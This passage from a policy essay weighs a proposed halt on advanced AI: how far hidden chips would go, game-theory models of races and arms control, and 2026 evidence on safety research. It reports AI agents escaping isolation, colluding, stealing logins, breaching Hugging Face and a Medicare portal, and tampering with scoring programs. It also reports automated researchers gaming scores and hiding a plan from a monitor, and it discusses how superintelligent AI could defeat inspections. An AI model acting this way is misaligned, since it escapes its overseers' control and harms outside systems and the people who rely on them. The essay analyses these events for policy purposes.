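Barnett counts only the experiments in each original paper, leaving out failed attempts and the later, larger tests that led companies to adopt a method. He also covers only methods that developers have made public and that apply to the main stage of training. These gaps make research appear to need less computing power than it does. But researchers who were short of chips would probably design smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so Barnett thinks the original researchers could have managed with less than they used.

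Researchers have also been using more hardware. Barnett finds that the computing capacity used to develop new methods has roughly doubled every year. If that continued to 2028, developing a typical method would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. Eight H100s would need ten years to perform that many operations, and 10,000 would need three days. Rising requirements could therefore stop a small private group while hardly slowing a state project.

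*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that researchers also need to test new methods in large models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed several well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more training it then needed to reach the same performance. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

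They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that its advantage was about 350 times for notable models of 2023. They attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more at larger scale. At very small scale, algorithms improved less over the period than hardware did.

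Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. But the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out the later use of trial-and-error training to improve reasoning.

The two studies are compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but proving its value took much more. That is a problem for a small group, but less so for a government, which could run thousands of small experiments and still have enough chips to test the best ideas at scale.

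### How far hidden chips would go

Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, though he says nobody really knows. The range seems plausible but somewhat optimistic compared with the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips already smuggled into China is more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, although a treaty would bring many of those chips into declared facilities.

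Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (released in 2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and training Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶. The table shows how long hidden chips would need for runs of these sizes and for a hypothetical run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The figures are based on each chip running without interruption at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed in a common number format. The draft treaty's chip limit is based on a faster, lower-precision format, which would cut these times by more than half.

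| Hidden H100-equivalents | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | 100 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58 days | Almost 4 years | 396 years |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 145 days | 40 years |
| 500,000 | 28 hours | 29 days | 8 years |

A covert project that reproduced Grok 4 would achieve little, because the treaty would leave existing models in use. To build something more dangerous, it would have to go well beyond those models. Nobody knows how much computing ASI would take, so the last column is only an example. The times also leave out experiments and failed runs, which could easily use more computing than the final run.

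A slow project gives other countries more time to find it. If they had a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a 10,000-chip project, the project would have about a 41 per cent chance of finishing a four-year training run unnoticed. A project with 500,000 chips could finish the same run in a month. But that many chips like the H100 would draw about 500 megawatts, around half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and somebody would have to build and supply the sites before the run began.

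The most worrying project may lie between these extremes. A government with 100,000 chips could train a model as large as Grok 4 in under five months, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it could hide that many chips.

### Better algorithms and failing chips

A hidden stock of chips would shrink as they broke, but each surviving chip could do more as algorithms improved. Nobody seems to have a good public estimate of how quickly AI chips wear out under constant use. The next table starts with 10,000 chips and assumes that one in ten fails each year. The middle column shows how many chips would be needed to do the same work as the surviving chips if algorithms had not improved since the first year.

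| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Equivalent chips after five years | Time for a run equal to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,900 | 6.7 years |
| 1.44 times (a third of the recent pace) | 37,000 | 13 months |
| 2.1 times | 241,000 | 60 days |
| 3 times | 1.4 million | 10 days |

The draft treaty and many other studies use the threefold rate. Gundlach and colleagues found that they could account for only 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.83 in the earlier study. Because the difference compounds, after five years the threefold rate gives the hidden project about six times as much effective computing as the 2.1 rate would. The row in the table for a third of the recent pace matches one supporter's guess about what would happen if the 500 most important researchers stopped work.

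Chip failure does little to offset any of these gains. To cancel progress of 1.44 times a year, 31 per cent of the chips would have to fail annually, and to cancel 2.1 times a year, 52 per cent would. A halt that lasts decades therefore depends much more on slowing algorithmic research than on waiting for hidden chips to fail.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests what better methods can do with limited hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a version of Llama 3 that performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If the figures are right, 10,000 of the same chips could complete the training in about 12 days.

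However, a covert project might improve far more slowly than AI has in recent years. The whole field contributed to the gains of the past decade, and companies kept increasing the size of their models throughout. If the largest improvements appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, a project with a fixed number of chips would have more and more trouble discovering them.

### Breaking the treaty in the open

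Algorithms developed in secret could also be dangerous even without a large hidden data centre. Under the draft treaty, owners would keep most of their chips and use them to run existing models. These chips would become available for training as soon as the treaty collapsed or a powerful country expelled the inspectors. Researchers use the term "compute overhang" for a reserve of computing power that developers could suddenly use to make AI much more capable.

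With a million declared chips, a government could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. A run 100 times as large would take almost four years with today's algorithms. But if a small secret team had made the algorithms 2.1 times as efficient each year for five years, the larger run would take about 35 days.

Other governments would notice the expulsion of inspectors immediately, but they might only have time to attack the data centres or start training runs of their own. Limiting the total number of declared chips and keeping each country's chips within reach of the others would each give them more time. Searching for secret buildings would not help with this danger.

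### If AI systems do the research

Automated research would weaken the limits that rely on monitoring people, because a covert project would need fewer people. If the project in the earlier example had 20 informed staff instead of 200, its risk of exposure over five years would fall from 63 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Interviews with leading researchers would also reveal less, because the project might not need any of them.

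AI systems that do research would still need chips. Even if each one required eight H100s, 5,000 chips could run 625 of them day and night, and in practice one group of chips can serve many copies at once. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware, which Scher thinks would make them considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Such models are also hard to recall once people have downloaded them. He therefore suggests that a treaty might have to prevent the development or spread of models that can do AI research, as well as monitor their use.

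Automation could also make algorithms improve faster. If automated researchers raised the efficiency gain to tenfold a year, 10,000 hidden chips would do the work of about 800,000 after two years, even with one in ten failing annually. Whether they could depends on how much experiments, rather than ideas, limit research. Scher says that no public evidence settles the question and that previous studies disagree. If most good ideas need testing on thousands of chips, a hidden project with a million automated researchers would spend much of its time waiting for results.

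Inspectors could use AI too. Scher suggests it could read all the code at a former frontier company and report only signs of banned research, which would protect the company's other secrets. Scher and Thiergart add that developers might be able to train AI systems to refuse to help break an international agreement. This would do little to stop a government that trained its own models or removed the safeguard from a stolen one.

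Inspectors might not have the advantage over a government hiding an AI project. Scher and Thiergart point out that today's standards for protecting data centres are designed for a worst case in which about 1,000 skilled people work on an attack for years. A government with advanced AI might be able to use the equivalent of 100,000 experts. It could find flaws in monitoring devices or break the codes that protect them, and inspectors might need years to replace the hardware. If the inspectors' own AI were misaligned, it might even sabotage the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to try to design methods now that would work against superintelligent AI.

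## What formal models say about secrecy and safety spending

Critics of a treaty expect secret developers to spend less on safety. Game theorists have studied a related question with formal models of races to build a dangerous technology. In the best-known model, secrecy about how close each team is to finishing makes the developers more careful. The critics, however, worry more about secrecy over how to make a system safe.

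### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

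A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

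Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They find one for each of three cases, where *n* is the number of teams and *s* can never exceed 1:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose *s* = µ / (*en*).
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
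- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins, with *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

If two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1, µ = 2) and have no information, both choose full safety (*s* = 1) and there is no risk. Cutting corners would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and it would add danger in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway.

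Suppose their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. With public information, it knows that its lead is only 0.4, so it must cut its safety to 0.4 to keep the weaker team from overtaking it by dropping all precautions. The risk of disaster rises to 60 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability were only 0.4, public information would remove the risk, because the leader would know it could take full precautions and still win.

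The table gives the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities.

| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Private information becomes much safer as µ rises, because a careless team wins only if both teams are weak. With public information, two strong teams can still be dangerously close in capability. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that public information can be safer when both enmity and µ are low.

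Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If five teams compete instead of two, and *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60 per cent with no information and 67 per cent with public information.

Rivals could also reduce the danger by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give away part of its profits. If both teams pledged half to causes they valued as highly as their own victory, enmity would in effect fall from 1 to 0.5. In the first row of the table, that would lower the risk with public information from 42 to 23 per cent. A covert project would struggle to make such a promise, since nobody would know it was in the race.

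A covert AI project would probably know how well its own systems worked but not how far other hidden projects had got, so the private-information case is the closest of the three. This model suggests that bitter rivals would take more care if a ban turned their open race into a hidden one.

### When revealing capability calms a race

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, each state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety level, but the first state's chance of winning is

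exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If the first state leads by 0.2, it wins about 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

Revealing capabilities reduces competition when it shows that states are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. But states that find they are close may cut safety drastically to get ahead.

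Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When *m* is low, even close rivals have little reason to cut corners, because a small lead hardly improves their chances. With private information, a weak state still fears that it is behind and keeps taking risks. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

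Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can make a state overreact. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their own 40. By contrast, South Africa's secret nuclear weapons did not start a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. These cases show how information affects the urge to compete, but they provide little evidence about how carefully engineers worked.

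The model can also include disasters that the loser causes. A team that is behind may run dangerous tests before anyone wins, as a covert AI project might. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this possibility raises the overall risk. Each side benefits less from its own care, so it has less reason to take precautions. Weak states may take more precautions, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the added risk.

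Nobody has measured *m* for AI. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively favour openness about capabilities while progress is still uncertain, but they warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs. A treaty should therefore be safer if members can see each other's progress while nobody knows which method will lead to ASI. But if building ASI becomes predictable and mainly requires more chips, an inspector's report that two rivals are level could prompt them to race.

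### Capability information and safety information

In both models, every team knows how to achieve safety if it is willing to slow down. This leaves out what the critics fear most, that a hidden team might be willing to slow down but not know how to make its work safe.

Suppose the teams in the two-team example have poorer safety methods when hidden, so their precautions are only a fraction *q* as effective as they would be in the open. This reduces the value of winning and the value of losing by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before, but the chance of a safe outcome is multiplied by *q*.

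With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the winner's safety level averages 0.67 with private information and 0.58 with public information. The hidden race is therefore safer than the open one only if *q* is above 0.875. If *q* is 0.75, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent in the hidden race and 42 per cent in the open one, because the loss of safety knowledge outweighs the extra caution that secrecy about capability produces.

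A treaty should also reduce the number of competitors. If it replaced five open teams with two hidden ones, *q* could fall to about 0.49 before the hidden race became more dangerous than the open one. A single covert project with no rivals would take every precaution it knew, so its risk would be 1 − *q*. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a treaty that removed most of the competition could lower the risk even if considerable safety knowledge were lost.

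Better safety knowledge doesn't always lower the risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models states that choose between deploying a powerful version of a technology and a weaker, better-understood one. Safety research makes the powerful version less dangerous, but it also makes states more willing to use it. For example, a state might reject the powerful version if it carried a 30 per cent risk of disaster and use the weaker one at 5 per cent. If research cut the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent, the state might switch to it, and the overall risk would triple.

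This matters most between states that are not bitter enemies, because they would otherwise have held back from using the dangerous version. Bitter enemies may already be using it, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. A desperate covert project could therefore benefit most from better safety methods, if it could get them.

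### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

A leader might persuade a laggard to stop by offering it knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a race between two states to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. In each period, both states decide whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both.

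Under one proposed pact between two states, the one that is behind in AI research (the laggard) stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents also become less likely because only one state is experimenting, and it shares only technology it has already tested.

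The leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race by sharing discoveries, which keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Money would not work, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. The laggard would foresee this and refuse.

When the stakes are high, the gap may have to be moderate for both sides to accept a sharing pact. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both sides accept the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share.

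The pact is closer to legal, inspected research than to a halt, because the leader keeps advancing until it builds the dangerous technology. Under a halt, the leader would have no new frontier discoveries to offer, so the treaty would have to reward restraint with something else, such as access to computing or help with narrow applications. In the model, the chance of an accident is also fixed, so a leader who no longer fears its rival doesn't become more careful, although the authors expect that it would in reality.

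### Why a state might refuse inspectors when it has nothing to hide

Political scientists have looked more closely at cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could secretly build weapons and a rival that could monitor it. If the rival sees a violation, it can end the deal and respond with weapons of its own, sanctions or war. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, the monitored state has no reason to cheat if

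[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it doesn't. *S* is the reward the state would lose if its cheating were exposed, *G* is what it would gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. Success also exposes the cheating, so the left-hand side is the expected loss from exposure and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

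For example, if λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detection in each period. If better methods raised λ to 15 per cent, they would need at least 76 per cent. A treaty on AI could face this problem as algorithms improved, because a covert project could succeed sooner.

Better access could provide the extra detection, but it might also help the rival to attack or to win an arms race. Inspectors may recruit spies or learn where a base is vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal fails if catching cheats requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow. They find that without this trade-off, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

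Between the world wars, for example, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain feared that inspectors would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

AI chips and data centres resemble those warships more than algorithms do. Inspectors could learn much from chip sales, satellite images and power use without reading anyone's code. To enforce a research ban, inspectors might need to interview scientists and examine experiments inside laboratories that hold commercial or military secrets. An inspector who understands a rival's training methods may be able to copy them. States would therefore find the research clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues harder to accept than its limits on chips, even if neither the United States nor China intended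 to cheat.

In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can sometimes make states more willing to take these risks and reach an agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may add a lightly monitored deal, while those that expect deception may risk agreeing to intensive inspections.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 paper mentioned earlier, examines whether a state would want to cheat. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing removes the risk of catastrophe, while racing carries a fixed 15 per cent risk. The results depend on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI, and the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

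The paper describes four possible situations. If a catastrophe seems damaging enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If the damage seems small, both race. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth situation, which is the most relevant to cheating, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful rival.

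In a simplified calculation, such a laggard is certain to win if it races and certain to lose if it pauses, and losing is worth nothing. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe victory would be. The laggard therefore races unless it thinks *C* is more than 5.7. If losing to a careful rival would still be worth 0.3, the threshold falls to 3.7.

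A hidden project might be more dangerous than an open one, which should make a well-informed government less willing to start it. If the risk were 30 per cent instead of 15, and losing were again worth nothing, the threshold would fall from 5.7 to 2.3. Critics who stress the danger of hidden work therefore also give governments a reason not to attempt it. But a government may not know the true risk, and officials who want the project may tell its leaders that it is safe.

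Uncertainty about whether ASI is possible makes a pause more attractive, because a state may gain nothing by racing. According to the paper, however, self-interest may not be enough, and a lack of verification could still prevent a moratorium.

### A cheat among countries that keep studying safety

The models divide up the problem in ways that leave a gap where the argument about going underground needs an answer.

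| Model | Can a state break an agreement in secret? | What determines the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | There is no agreement to break | The winner's choice of safety level |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | There is no agreement to break | The winner's choice, or both sides' choices |
| Stafford and colleagues | There is no agreement to break | Which version a state deploys and how well it understands it |
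| Stafford and Trager | Not in the main model, but two extensions allow imperfect monitoring | A fixed chance of an accident |
| Coe and Vaynman | Yes | War or an arms race, since accidents play no part |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | No | A fixed 15 per cent risk for a state that races |

None of these models includes a treaty member that secretly builds dangerous AI while other members continue to study safety. Suppose such a project would carry a 30 per cent risk today, and lawful research could cut that risk by a tenth each year. A project that succeeded after ten years would carry a risk of about 10 per cent if its staff had used that research and 30 per cent if they had not. The *h* in the break-even inequality would therefore depend on when the project succeeded and on how much of the research its staff could read and apply.

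The model would also need to include the fear of discovery, which could make even a lone project hurry. A covert team might have a finished system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Another year of testing would halve that risk, but inspectors would have a 20 per cent chance of finding the project during the year. If the team values a safe success at 1 and both disaster and discovery at 0, using the system immediately is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), so the team does better not to wait. If inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance of finding the project, waiting would be worth 0.81, so the team would test. Better inspection should stop more hidden projects, but it could also make those that remain less careful.

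## How restriction affects AI safety research and the sharing of its results

A halt gives safety researchers more time, but the time helps little if they need new frontier models to make progress. Critics of a halt say that researchers do need them, and that developers working in secret would stop sharing what they learn about safety. AI companies' actions and publications in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

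### Whether safety research needs new models

Belrose supports her argument about feedback with the history of alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, debated philosophy and ran small experiments on simple programs that learned by trial and error. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and left the field with some misleading ideas. Once large language models were available, researchers quickly learned to train the models on people's ratings of their answers and to use models to criticise other models' work. She expects a pause to bring back this stagnation, with plausible theories surviving because nobody can test them.

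Early safety research on simple systems produced useful results. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used Atari games and simulated robots to show how to train AI on human ratings, a method developers later applied to language models. Small experiments also revealed reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing program from about a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

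But researchers limited to weaker models such as GPT-4 would probably not have discovered some of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The agents were working separately on a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, traded login details and divided up the work. Some neglected their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which it had allowed models to work together.

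Scher and colleagues agree with Belrose that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in very advanced systems, but they draw the opposite conclusion, because a mistake with such a system might be impossible to correct. Belrose expects AI to improve gradually, so that each model is only a little more powerful than the last and developers can fix its faults before building the next. If she is right, continuing to build is a reasonable way to learn, but if AI can improve suddenly, the same approach could lead to a failure that kills everyone.

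A halt that began now would also leave researchers much better off than they were before 2020, because they could keep studying today's models for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that models anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. Belrose herself argues that AI is far easier to study than a brain, since researchers can read and change every number inside a model.

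An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how much researchers can learn from an existing model. The company took a large model and trained it further on 80 real training tasks that made cheating possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the program that scored it. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The researchers had deliberately reproduced some of the worst behaviour of 2026 without building a more capable model. The draft treaty would allow such an experiment if the extra training stayed within its limits.

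Casper and Mindermann also write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. In those cases, too few companies were willing to use what researchers already knew, and a stronger model would not have helped.

### AI systems as safety researchers

AI could change this argument by doing much of the safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can already do some of this research. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic, which hopes to automate alignment research.

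For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator the agent could not alter scored the outcome. The five agents could read one another's results before trying again.

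The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model was honest in 60 per cent of tests and training raised this to 90 per cent, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap (0.3 / 0.4). Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault into one score, which fell to zero if a method failed to improve on any of them. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

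The agents found useful methods for all ten faults, and these closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also improved the models' behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared these methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to work. The humans offered ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the humans earned $150.

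The contest was unequal because each human submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods and only their best result counted. The agents' lead also looks larger against the average human idea than against the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the average human idea closed 20 per cent, but the best AI method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, and suggest that AI could find promising methods for people to refine.

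The study shows that AI can speed up some safety work, but not that safety work needs stronger AI, because Chen and colleagues did not compare a stronger automated researcher with a weaker one on the same task. Opus 4.8 already exists, so a halt that left current models in use would keep this benefit. Belrose's argument was stronger in 2023, when no model could have done this work.

In the experiment most relevant to superintelligence, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best set contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a common index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. A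 superintelligent system might differ from its human and AI supervisors far more than these two models do from each other.

Every fault in the study also had a test, so the agents had a score to improve. Nobody has a reliable test for a system that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not show how badly its models would behave in the summer's security incidents. Chen and colleagues add that harder faults may appear only during days of independent work, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

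The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In a few cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that checked its code. None of these became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely heavily on AI systems to solve alignment. Early human-level systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. But a treaty that controlled the use of AI for research could take away safety researchers' best tool unless it made an exception for safety work.

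### What companies did when they paused

Supporters of a halt expect some of the people and chips it frees from capability research to move to safety. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen security. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

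Anthropic also froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month that spring. It had been creating tasks faster than it could check them, and some accidentally rewarded cheating. During the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and fixed those tasks before using them again. This is good evidence for slowing down, because development had been moving faster than the safety checks could keep up with. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks while it built a system to detect attempts to escape.

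OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs after the Hugging Face attack and used more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that alignment's share of the company's computing had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he did not give the earlier figure. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search past training records for other incidents.

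These pauses show that companies can redirect people and chips quickly, but they are a poor guide to a long legal ban. Both companies kept selling their models, and their staff expected to return to building new ones. Much of the work done during the pauses also prepared for the next model. A company that is about to train a model has a strong reason to stop its training tasks from rewarding cheating, but it has much less reason if the law forbids the training.

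A ban would probably shrink research budgets as well. If a company spends 12 per cent of its research budget on alignment and a ban cuts the whole budget by 80 per cent, the company would have to raise alignment's share to 60 per cent to spend the same amount. It might do so if success would end the ban. But its competitors would benefit equally from any progress, so each company would be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

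Under a treaty, companies would still have some commercial reasons to do safety research. They could keep selling existing models, and Casper and Mindermann write that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back customers. That should encourage companies to work on making models honest and resistant to hackers. They would have less reason to research how to control systems much smarter than people, because nobody would be selling such systems. Governments would have to pay for most of that research, and a treaty without a budget for it could leave safety research weaker than it is now.

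### What laboratories share

Leading laboratories publish a lot about safety, but they choose what to publish and when. There is no public count of how much they withhold. Anthropic released the code for its automated researchers so that others could use it. It also claims in its summary that the winning method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, but doesn't describe that training there, so readers can't check the figure.

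Anthropic's risk reports are similarly mixed. The 186-page August edition revealed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than any it sold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights the same report's disclosure that filters meant to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. The public learned of this about four months after it ended.

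When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents working on sycophancy from reading one another's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Without the survey of published research, it fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each comparison used only one run, so chance could explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, isolation would hurt a hidden team's safety work, and presumably its capability research too.

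The Hugging Face attack led to unusually full disclosure. Hugging Face revealed it on 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and admitted it the next day. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published 91 pages of their own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Its report was also less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code.

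The outside investigators improved the public account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes attempts to look up answers as a main cause. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's account also mentions the scoring program, but METR's makes it much clearer that the agents were trying to hide their cheating. Developers who thought the agents only wanted answers might protect the answers and leave the scoring program exposed.

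OpenAI still controlled much of what the investigators could do. It chose the dates they could examine, and its own handling of the incident was outside their remit. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. It also admits that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

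OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

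OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, published its long report on Hugging Face two weeks later, and told Australia two weeks after that. Kwon apologised at a hearing on 6 October and said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Incident | Date | Developer aware | Others informed |
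|---|---|---|---|
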